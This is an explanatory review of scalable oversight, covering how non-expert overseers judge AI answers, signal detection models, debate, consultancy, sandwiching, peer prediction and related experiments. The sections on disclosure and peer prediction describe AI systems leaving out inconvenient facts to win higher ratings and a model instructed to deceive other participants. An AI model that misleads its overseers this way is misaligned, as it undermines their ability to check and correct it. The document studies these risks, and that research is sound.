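# How well people can judge AI work they do not understand

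## What it means to judge work one does not understand

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge the systems' output. Paid raters pick the better of two answers, testers mark answers right or wrong, and engineers and doctors read and approve a system's drafts before anyone acts on them. Researchers call this human oversight, and the person who judges is the overseer. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write code and legal arguments for people who could not have written either, so the overseer often lacks the knowledge that would make judging easy. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system.

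Suppose a layperson has to accept or reject an AI's answer about the law of evidence, the rules on what a court may hear. A van hits a cyclist. A bystander shouts, in shock, that the van ran a red light, and then walks off. At the trial, a police officer who heard the shout offers to repeat it to the jury. The AI says she may not, because the shout is hearsay (a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts) and courts exclude hearsay. The layperson looks up "hearsay" and the definition fits. The answer is still wrong, at least in American federal courts, whose rules allow a statement about a startling event if the speaker was still in shock from it. The layperson would not learn about this exception from the definition alone.

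That question is made up, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 106 freelancers, few of them with any experience of law, in much the same position. Each worked through 48 two-option questions on evidence law, contract law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 supplied an answer to each, with its reasoning. The instructions described these answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and gave no figure. GPT-4 was right on exactly 36 of the 48, or 75%, because the researchers had chosen the questions to produce that rate. Participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each option was at three points: before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they had read it, and after about twenty minutes of online research.

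### What the overseer produces and where it goes

The slider records both a verdict and a confidence level. Recchia and colleagues counted a participant as correct if the final setting gave the right option more than 50%, and as half correct at exactly 50%. Because there were only two options, rejecting one meant choosing the other, so participants supplied a correction with no extra work. In most real work, rejecting an answer doesn't supply a better one. Someone who rejects a ten-page legal memo still needs a sound one, and explaining what is wrong with it takes more knowledge than suspecting that something is. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) name labels, reward signals and critiques as forms of supervision, and each requires something different from the person who supplies it.

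Developers use some verdicts to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they repeatedly ask people which output is better, train a model to predict the answers, and then adjust the AI until its output scores well on that model. If one rater in fifty accepts the hearsay answer by accident, the other forty-nine probably outweigh the mistake. If most raters accept it, training favours answers that confidently cite a rule and leave out the exception, even on questions that no rater ever saw.

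Developers use other verdicts to evaluate a finished system, adding them up to decide whether it is good enough to release. The total can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, if the mistakes in each direction balance. If raters wrongly approve work more often than they wrongly reject it, the system looks better than it is.

In ordinary use, each sign-off decides a single case, so mistakes don't average out. Suppose the layperson is the cyclist, arguing her own claim without a lawyer. If she accepts a bad answer from the AI, she loses the officer's testimony. If she rejects a good one, she loses an afternoon and perhaps pays a lawyer's fee. Which mistake is worse depends on the work, so a single accuracy figure seldom shows whether overseers are good enough.

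### Counting the mistakes

The table shows how three overseers might judge 100 answers from an AI that is right on 75 of them. The counts are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Overseer | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Layperson | 65 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 75% |
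| Specialist | 73 | 2 | 3 | 22 | 95% |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, the answer known to be correct. Approving a wrong answer is a false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is a false rejection. The layperson approves 15 of the 25 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 60%, and rejects 10 of the 75 right ones, a false rejection rate of about 13%. For a client who sees only the 80 approved answers, the error rate is 19%, because 15 of them are wrong. The 60% and the 19% describe the same 15 mistakes, so a reader of any study has to check which rate it reports. A developer who used the layperson's approvals to score the AI would also credit it with 80% when it got 75% right.

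The person who accepts everything scores 75% and catches no error at all. That score is the deference baseline, the accuracy an overseer would get by always accepting the AI's answer, and it always equals the AI's own accuracy. The layperson reads and thinks and still only matches it, because the ten errors caught exactly pay for the ten good answers thrown away. An overseer beats the baseline only by catching more errors than the number of right answers he or she rejects. (In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, where participants questioned a chatbot, they finished slightly below it.)

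The baseline also rises as AI improves. If the same layperson, with the same error rates, judges 100 answers from an AI that gets 95 right, they catch 2 of the 5 errors and reject about 13 good answers. Their accuracy is 84%, compared with 95% for accepting every answer. Checking would still be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about six times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a restaurant tip.

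Studies of how people work with machines often distinguish over-reliance, following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, failing to follow it when it is right. For the layperson in the table, these are the 15 and the 10. Both terms imply a cause, but the counts alone cannot show whether reliance on the AI explains a person's judgment. Someone who already believed that courts never admit second-hand statements would have accepted the AI's answer about the police officer without relying on the AI at all. Participants also set the slider before they saw GPT-4's answer, so comparing that setting with the later ones shows how far the answer, and then the research, moved them.

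Overseers are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right. Bowman and colleagues, whose questions have four options, sort answers into bands centred on 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100% confidence, compare each band's accuracy with its centre, and average the gaps. If answers in the 42% band are right 39% of the time, the gap for that band is 3 percentage points. A well-calibrated overseer can still be useless. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a person who accepts them all with 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify any of the 25 wrong ones. Confidence is useful when it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones, because somebody can then send the low-confidence answers to a specialist.

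### Four ways to arrive at the same wrong verdict

The layperson who accepts the hearsay answer may simply lack knowledge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) distinguishes two forms of this. People may not know the relevant facts, as when a question about medical malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, or the question may require more reasoning than a person can do, as in designing the best transit system for a city.

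The layperson may know enough to judge the work and still lean towards accepting it. Signal detection theory formally separates response bias, a tendency to accept or reject work regardless of its quality, from sensitivity, the ability to tell right work from wrong. Someone who has just read that the AI is mostly right has a reason to lean towards accepting its work. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect evidence against it, pushes the same way. So does confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, after reading the AI's answer, the layperson searches for "hearsay" rather than "exceptions to hearsay".

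Or the layperson may make too little effort. A few minutes' reading would turn up the exception, but a tired person paid a flat fee stops before finding it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment spent a median of seven minutes on a question, which the researchers suspect was not enough. Effort can make up for some missing knowledge, since twenty minutes online teaches a person some law, though not as much as a law degree would.

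The fourth cause lies in the AI's training rather than in the overseer. Training on human approval removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors tend to be convincing. Irving and Askell point out that this can happen without any intention to deceive. A system that learns only from human judgements may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best, so its answers may sound plausible but be wrong in ways that are hard to see. With the same knowledge and diligence, a layperson would judge such a system's work less accurately than that of a system whose mistakes were random.

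A single false acceptance looks the same whichever of these causes produced it, but the remedies are very different. A textbook won't help a tired reader, and a bonus for accuracy won't help someone spot an exception they have never heard of. Experiments therefore try to change one cause while holding the others constant.

The word "incentives" is confusing here because it can refer to the overseer's or the AI's. An overseer's incentives are pay, praise and the fear of blame. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, some participants could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of a flat rate. An AI's incentives are the reward signal in its training, a number that rises when raters approve. An overseer's incentives can affect the AI's. Paying raters by the item encourages haste, and hasty approvals reward the AI for answers that read well at a glance. If a study found that bonuses make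 overseers more careful, we still wouldn't know how well those overseers cope with a system that was rewarded in training for winning them over.

### Setting up a fair test

Few research teams can train a system against their own participants, so many assign the AI a side instead. In consultancy, one AI argues to the overseer for an answer the experimenter assigns it, right or wrong. The assigned answer is usually wrong half the time, which lowers the deference baseline to 50% and gives the researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. Recchia and colleagues object that this differs from real oversight, where the overseer knows the AI's own answer and has good reason to expect it to be right. In open consultancy, the AI argues for its own answer, as GPT-4 did with the freelancers, so the baseline returns to the AI's own accuracy. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024,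 also wanted the AI to be trained on how well it convinced the evaluator. Later experimenters, including Recchia and colleagues, have mostly skipped this training, so their open consultants are probably less persuasive than the ones Roger had in mind.

Debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, has two AIs argue for opposing answers and the overseer pick one. In the cyclist's case, the opposing AI would bring up the exception for startled statements, and the layperson would only have to check that it exists. The hope is that true answers are easier to defend than false ones against a competent opponent. Irving and Askell call this a hypothesis. They expect debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it, so a judge with strong enough confirmation bias could end up further from the truth than before.

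All of these designs need somebody who knows the right answer. The overseers who matter most judge work that nobody can check, so nobody can say whether their verdicts are right. Irving and Askell point out that if there were another source of truth, developers would train on it directly instead of using debate, and if there is none, nobody can measure whether debate found the answer. They propose testing debate on questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. For example, two specialists could argue a point in their own field before a layperson, with one of them told to lie and the field's agreed answer taken as the truth. Such questions are hard to find, because specialists must be certain of the answer while the wrong answer still looks plausible to everyone else. Recchia and colleagues adapted their evidence-law questions from a preparation book for the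 American bar exam. They cut the options to one right and one wrong, and disguised the questions with irrelevant details and new phrasing so that participants could not simply look up the answers. Legal experts then checked that each question still had a clear answer, and finally the researchers searched for the new versions on Google to make sure that the originals did not come up.

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, turned this idea into a research programme and named it "sandwiching". Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, which lack a clear signal of success like winning or losing a game of Go. She proposed picking a fuzzy task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then finding out how the less able group can reach the judgements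 of the more able one. Her example was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had absorbed far more about illness than the average person giving advice on Reddit but still fell short of a doctor. The experts take no part in the training. In Bowman and colleagues' version, they only score the non-experts' results at the end, and in practice an answer key often replaces them.

Sandwiching experiments can use participants who lack either the knowledge or the time to do a task well alone. Bowman and colleagues gave some participants exam questions on subjects they had not studied, and gave others five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that takes at least 15 minutes to read. Both groups needed the model's help. But a hurried reader can understand the relevant passage once they find it, while the layperson in the evidence case may read the rule and still misapply it. A method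 that helps people who lack time may therefore do little for people who lack knowledge.

A reader who commented on Cotra's post doubted that clever techniques would solve the sandwiching problem. The reader argued that a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract is already in such an experiment, and that after centuries of practice, an owner who also knew the law would still get a much better contract. This is a fair point about how hard the problem is, though a model, unlike a lawyer, can be reset and asked the same question twenty times. Cotra's own worry is that once a system outperforms every human at a task, no experts are left to score the result. She assumes that methods that had worked across many subjects and levels of ability would keep working past that point, provided no expert knowledge had leaked into them, and she says she is very unsure what checking them would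 then look like. A sandwiching experiment cannot test that assumption directly, because the test would need experts who were better than the system.

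## What theory predicts about knowledge, effort and incentives

When no expert can score an overseer's verdicts, any estimate of how good those verdicts are has to come from theory. Theory is also useful when experts can score them, because it gives the best score an overseer could reach with the knowledge they have and shows whether more care, more pay or a different reward for the AI could raise that score.

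### Sensitivity and the cut-off

Suppose the layperson reads 100 AI answers about evidence law and feels some degree of suspicion about each. Wrong answers raise more suspicion on average, but some right answers sound odd and some wrong ones sound fine. Signal detection theory models these levels of suspicion as two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. In the basic version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people who work with automatic classifiers, the curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the layperson cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The layperson rejects answers that raise suspicion above some cut-off, and the position of that cut-off is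 their response bias.

Anyone who knows both error rates can work out d′. The layperson in the earlier table rejected 40% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, which implies a d′ of about 0.9. The specialist rejected 88% and 3%, which implies about 3.1.

The next table shows how one overseer with a d′ of 1 judges 100 answers, 25 of them wrong. On the suspicion scale, the distribution for right answers peaks at 0 and the distribution for wrong answers peaks at 1. The last column gives the total harm, counting each needless rejection as 1 and each missed error as 10.

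| Cut-off | Errors caught (of 25) | Right answers rejected (of 75) | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 75% | 250 |
| 1.6 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 78% | 185 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 69% | 100 |
| −0.7 | 23.9 | 56.9 | 42% | 68 |
| Rejects everything | 25 | 75 | 25% | 75 |

The neutral cut-off is 0.5, halfway between the peaks. With it, the overseer correctly judges 69% of the right answers and 69% of the wrong ones, and so scores six points less than someone who accepts everything without reading.

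To find the best cut-off, compare the heights of the two curves. An answer with suspicion x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely under the wrong-answer curve as under the right-answer curve. The overseer should reject it when that ratio exceeds the odds that an answer is right, multiplied by the cost of a needless rejection and divided by the cost of a missed error. Solving for x gives:

cut-off = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(odds of being right × cost of needless rejection ÷ cost of missed error)

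The best cut-off therefore depends on how common errors are, how sensitive the overseer is and how serious each kind of mistake is. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same inputs. With a d′ of 1, 25% of answers wrong and both kinds of mistake equally serious, the best cut-off is 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.6. The overseer then catches 27% of the errors and reaches 78% accuracy. No other cut-off does better, so a d′ of 1 adds at most three points to the 75% accuracy of always deferring.

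If only 5% of the answers are wrong, the best cut-off rises to about 3.4. In 10,000 answers, the overseer would catch about 4 of the 500 errors and reject about 3 of the 9,500 right answers, for an accuracy of 95.01%. This is the most accurate policy for someone who sees so little difference between right and wrong work, though an observer would probably call it automation bias. The specialist, with a d′ of 3.1, could still reach 98%.

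If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, and 25% of answers are again wrong, the best cut-off falls to −0.7. The overseer then catches 96% of the errors but rejects 76% of the right answers, judging 42% of all answers correctly. A manager who looked only at accuracy might replace this person with someone who approves everything and does almost four times as much harm. But the overseer does only slightly better than a rule that rejects every answer (68 units of harm per 100 answers, compared with 75), so the client gets little benefit from the AI. Low sensitivity matters less when errors are rarer. If 5% of answers are wrong and the relative harms are the same, an overseer using the best cut-off catches 44% of the errors, rejects 13% of the right answers and does 40 units of harm per 100 answers, compared with 50 for accepting everything.

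A change in accuracy can therefore come from a change in either d′ or the cut-off. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which models overseers that are language models, sets out two ways a long, rigorous-looking record of the AI's working could affect them. It could make errors harder to see, which lowers d′. Or it could make the overseer more suspicious, which moves the cut-off so that the overseer rejects more good answers, without necessarily changing d′. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that once an AI recommends an answer, people judge the recommendation along with the task, and this changes how much evidence they require before they decide.

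The model makes two simplifications. It gives each overseer a single d′ for a whole set of answers, although a layperson may catch every arithmetic error and miss every omitted exception. It also treats the AI's errors as fixed, but training on human approval moves the wrong-answer curve towards the right-answer curve, which lowers d′ even though the overseer is no less able. If d′ falls from 1 to 0.5 with 25% of answers wrong, the best possible accuracy falls from 78% to 75.1%, barely above the 75% an overseer gets by accepting every answer.

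### When more effort is worth it

Checking takes time, and time costs the overseer something, if only tiredness. Let s(t) be the overseer's d′ after t minutes on an answer, A(s) the accuracy it allows at the best cut-off, b the bonus for a correct verdict and c the cost of a minute. The overseer's expected gain is b × A(s(t)) − c × t, so another minute is worthwhile only while

b × A′(s) × s′(t) > c

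where A′(s) is the accuracy gained per unit of sensitivity and s′(t) is the sensitivity gained per minute. If the overseer cannot interpret the evidence, s′(t) is zero, and no bonus makes the left side larger than zero. Someone who knows no Lojban learns nothing from an hour with a Lojban sentence, whatever the hour pays. With a grammar book the same hour might teach them something, and then a bonus could matter. Pay and help are therefore complements, and the prediction is that a bonus does more for a hurried reader who understands the subject than for a patient one who doesn't.

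Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) state the same idea more generally in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. The value of a piece of information is the payoff from the best choice after seeing it, minus the payoff from the choice one would have made anyway, minus its price. Evidence that could never change the verdict has negative value if it takes time to read.

The middle term, A′(s), implies that novices have to learn quite a lot before their accuracy improves noticeably. With 25% of answers wrong, the best possible accuracy is 75% at a d′ of 0, 75.1% at 0.5, 78% at 1 and 87% at 2. A novice who expects to learn only a little therefore has little reason to start. Better AI further weakens the motive to learn. At a d′ of 1, a small gain in sensitivity adds about one-eightieth as much accuracy when 5% of answers are wrong as when 25% are. A bonus that weighed missed errors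 more heavily would restore much of the motive.

Pay can also raise accuracy without any learning. An overseer who starts at the neutral cut-off goes from 69% to 78% just by accepting more work, without spending extra time. A bonus for each error found would instead lead overseers to accept less. So higher scores among paid overseers do not show that pay made them better at telling good work from bad unless the experiment also reports both error rates. The condition also assumes that overseers know how much a minute of checking teaches them. Someone who wrongly believes their research is helping will spend the time and finish more confident but no more accurate.

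### Rewarding the AI for disclosure

If it is impractical for the overseer to acquire the knowledge, the designer can instead try to reward the AI for behaviour that makes that knowledge unnecessary. Letting the overseer read an answer before rating it is not enough. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of an event that the overseer thinks has a 10% chance of happening. The AI knows a persuasive fact that would raise this estimate to 40%, and a second fact that would bring it back down to 20%. An overseer who sees both facts moves from 10% to 20%. An overseer who sees only the first moves to 40%, feels they have learned much more, and gives a higher rating. The rating therefore rewards the AI for leaving out the second fact, even though everything the overseer read was true.

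In the hearsay answer, the AI likewise stated a true rule and left out the exception. Economists have studied this problem among sellers, lobbyists and litigants. In their basic model, an interested party, such as a seller, can prove what it knows or keep quiet, but cannot lie. A sophisticated buyer then assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out. The seller with the best product proves its quality, which makes the silent sellers look worse on average, so the next best seller speaks up too, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. But this works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have disclosed. A layperson who has never heard of the exception can't be suspicious when the AI leaves it out.

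Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing parties at all. For one who lacks sophistication or information, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose one AI earns a reward if the layperson concludes that the officer may testify, and another earns a reward if they conclude that she may not. The law supports one conclusion or the other, so one of the AIs gains by producing the text of the exception.

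This argument depends on several assumptions, some of which fit language models badly. The economic model assumes that parties cannot lie, because others can check their evidence and punish falsehoods. A language model can invent a precedent, so the argument works only for evidence that the layperson can check at its source, such as the text of a court rule. The parties must also have the relevant information. If neither AI has it, neither will mention the exception, and the layperson learns nothing from their silence. This is a real risk when both AIs are copies of one model, because they have the same gaps.

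The cost of disclosure must also be low. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who bear a cost when they disclose evidence, so each discloses only evidence favourable enough to justify that cost. If a party stays silent about borderline evidence, the judge forms a worse opinion than the evidence deserves, and the benefit of disclosing is that it corrects this opinion. When there is a second party, the first expects the second's evidence to move the judge, on average, towards the truth as the first sees it. That would partly correct the judge's opinion without the first party disclosing anything, so the first party discloses less. The judge gains the second party's evidence but loses some of the first's, and can end up worse off than with one party alone, even when the two parties want opposite things.

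If parties are penalized for concealing information rather than for disclosing it, the effect reverses. Each party then discloses more when the other does, and the judge always gains from adding another party. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In AI training, the designer would set the penalties. Adding an opposing AI is probably safer if the designer penalizes omissions discovered later, which discourages concealment, than if the designer penalizes long answers, which discourages disclosure.

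### Rewarding the AI for exposing lies

Debate drops the assumption that nobody lies. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed it, rested their case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. The opponent also chooses where to look, so the overseer doesn't have to search the whole argument.

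Formally, an AI should open with an argument it can defend against every possible reply, and every reply to its answers, until the overseer sides with it. The overseer judges only the replies the AIs actually make, but both AIs have to be careful because the opponent could have made any of the others. In the hearsay case, if one AI answers the exception by saying that the bystander had already calmed down, the dispute is now about one person's state of mind instead of the law of evidence, and the layperson may be able to settle it from the witness statements.

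Debate therefore assumes that the overseer can settle whatever question remains at the end, and that the truth is no harder to defend than to attack. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example that breaks the second assumption. In their version of such a game, each copy of an AI is rewarded for how much its contribution improves the overseer's decision in hindsight. The overseer starts out preferring option 0, but option 1 is better. One low-cost piece of information points to option 1, another misleadingly refutes it, and rebutting that refutation costs 100. No copy can profitably give the rebuttal, so none gives the true information in the first place, and the overseer stays with the wrong option. The same would happen with a technical truth that takes a page to explain and a sentence to cast doubt on.

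Debate can also help an overseer by showing a second answer, even if the arguments add nothing. An overseer with a d′ of 1 who sees a right answer and a wrong answer side by side, and picks the less suspicious one, is right 76% of the time if the two impressions are independent. The overseer doesn't need to know how often the AI is right. An overseer who also knows which answer the AI would have given, and that the AI is right 75% of the time, can reach 82% by combining this information with the two impressions. An experiment that compares debate with a single unopposed answer therefore has to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of seeing the alternative.

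### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction requires even less of the overseer, who never judges the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it from research on getting honest reports from crowds. In slides on the paper, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is 4 because travelling around the circle adds a turn. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can often predict that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4. A person who cannot do the puzzle could therefore identify the better reasoner from the predictions alone.

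In the version for language models, one model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely the target answer is before and after it reads the source answer. The source's score is log P(target given source) − log P(target), summed over all targets and predictors. If the predictor gives the target answer a 20% chance before reading the source answer and a 40% chance after, that adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. The answers include the full reasoning, which was 300 to 1,000 words long in most of the experiments, so a good answer to the circle puzzle can give the predictor reasons to expect others to answer 3.

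Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that when all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers from everyone are an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying alone, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They call the shared beliefs unrealistic and prove a second theorem for models that disagree. It requires a large and varied pool, which must be larger when the models disagree more or when the incentives must come closer to perfect honesty. With modest values (four possible answers, beliefs that differ by a factor of at most 2.7, answers that shift a prediction by at most the same factor, a remaining gain from lying of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence), their formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors. This condition is sufficient, so smaller pools may work, but the theorem does not cover them.

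Their experiments used much smaller pools. In one, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one copy was told to deceive. The predictor had only 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it on peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the loss. Training on ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less. The method separated honest from deceptive answers better as the participants grew larger relative to the predictor. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak predictor has to depend on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer damages its prediction more and earns a lower score.

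Other results are less encouraging. With a predictor of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A much smaller predictor usually still favoured honesty. The results also depend on the subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across categories of mathematics questions, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In another test, more correct answers scored higher when the predictor had 500 million parameters but lower when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible, but it again requires ground truth, at least on similar questions.

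The method has two gaps that matter most for systems that know more than anyone else. First, it rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so if every model believes that the circle turns three times, they all score well by saying so. Second, a model that knows something no other participant knows gets no reward for revealing it, because that knowledge doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse pool, so that no model can be sure that it alone knows something, but in their slides they call this closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

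### Answers that look the same

In all of these schemes, the overseer can still see some difference between answers, if only in the last step of a debate. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, sets out what follows when they can't. He treats an overseer as a way of sorting everything they might see into groups whose members look identical to them. His one axiom is that the overseer's behaviour depends on an input only through how it looks, so two inputs in the same group get the same verdict. If a sound legal answer and an unsound one look the same to a layperson, they will accept both or reject both, and one verdict will be wrong whatever bonus they are offered and whatever cut-off they use.

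The result nearly restates the axiom, but it has useful consequences. Overseers can't report their own blind spots, because anything they report, including their confidence, will be the same for two answers they can't tell apart. Mahran also proves that another monitor adds something only if it can separate a pair that the existing monitors confuse. This is consistent with signal detection theory, in which averaging two laypeople's independent impressions raises d′ from 1 to 1.41 and the best achievable accuracy from 78% to 82%. Averaging reduces random misreadings but not ignorance that the two people share, so three laypeople who have never heard of the exception are no better than one at noticing that it is missing.

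Mahran's axiom describes an overseer whose knowledge stays fixed from one answer to the next. Real overseers learn, and one who has read about the exception sorts answers differently. Mahran also notes that two inputs seen together form a new input, which the theorem doesn't cover. A layperson who can't tell two answers apart on different days may see the difference when they are on one page, which is part of the case for debate. Comparing several sources of information can help in the same way. If an AI writes its own account of what it did but can't alter the system logs, an overseer who compares the two can be misled only about things the logs don't record.

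### Splitting the task into parts

The remaining option is to divide work that is too hard to judge into easier parts, check each part, and combine the verdicts. An expert could settle the answers to Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, but much important work is fuzzy in Cotra's sense. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The paper is concerned with fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and its main example is deciding whether the evidence shows that a new AI system is safe to deploy.

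Splitting such a task still leaves parts that require judgement. One part might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about the system under review. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer can invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current schemes, including debate, assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. If a conclusion depends on ten parts, and the overseer judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten verdicts are right only about 60% of the time.

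An overseer can judge each part correctly and still combine the judgments wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose that an overseer starts at even odds and that each paper doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how such systems behave, and the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore worthless, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 5%, about fifty times higher. An overseer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong with any of them and could miss that they all depend on the same theory.

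Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to overlap more in AI research than in human research, because copies of a model share their training and parameters, and the people who review them share biases too. A debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions that fails if any step is wrong, so it has no obvious way to handle ten weak reasons that might all fail together. An overseer could ask the AI to pick the few papers that matter most. That would leave fewer overlaps to track, but the overseer would have to trust the AI's choice.

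Their paper presents an argument but no experiments. They accept that splitting a task still helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and leave open how often that is true of safety research. As a test, they propose a sandwiching experiment on work that has overlapping evidence.

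## Experiments with overseers who lack subject knowledge

A sandwiching experiment needs a gap in knowledge between subject specialists and the people who judge the AI's work. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a question set that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, gives an idea of how wide that gap can be. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a PhD in the right field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for problems they noticed in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing would have given 25%, so their research added about nine points.

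The question writers tried to write questions that people could not answer by searching the web, so GPQA probably shows the gap at its widest. A subset called GPQA Diamond exaggerates the gap further, because it keeps only the 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. GPQA also tests whether people can produce an answer, and spotting a mistake in someone else's worked solution may be easier. GPQA is now out of date for sandwiching experiments. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions at their release, but Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* now calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that leading models score too high for it to tell them apart.

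Newer question sets show a similar gap, and AI closes much of it. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. Novices with models also beat specialists who had only the internet on three of the four sets the specialists attempted. But the models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so many of those novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. Zhang concludes that the novices were not getting the best work from the models.

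Novices may also find a good answer hard to use in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to language models did not make novices more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. Few people in either group finished it, so the comparison is weak. The researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to decide what to ask next. The trial didn't test that explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that part of the difficulty was manual skill.

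### Exam questions and a story too long to read

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people who chat with an unreliable model can outperform both the model alone and themselves without help. To study people who lack knowledge, they used MMLU, a collection of practice questions for exams from high-school to professional level. To study people who lack time, they used QuALITY, the reading test with the five-minute limit. A data-labelling company supplied five participants for each task. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 with no help, not even a web search. The model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, had trained it with RLHF to be a helpful assistant.

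The researchers dropped one participant from each group because both outscored the model when working alone. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, compared with 57% and 49% for the remaining participants. The sandwich design depends on participants being able to learn from the model, and these two could have learned little. But dropping them also made it harder to see cases where the model's help doesn't improve on what a person already knows.

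| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| The model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and used the version that scored highest on a model of human preferences. Participants' answers were combined in a vote that gave more weight to more confident participants. People working with the model beat the best result for the model alone by about ten points on both tasks, so they did clearly better than they would have by simply accepting its answers.

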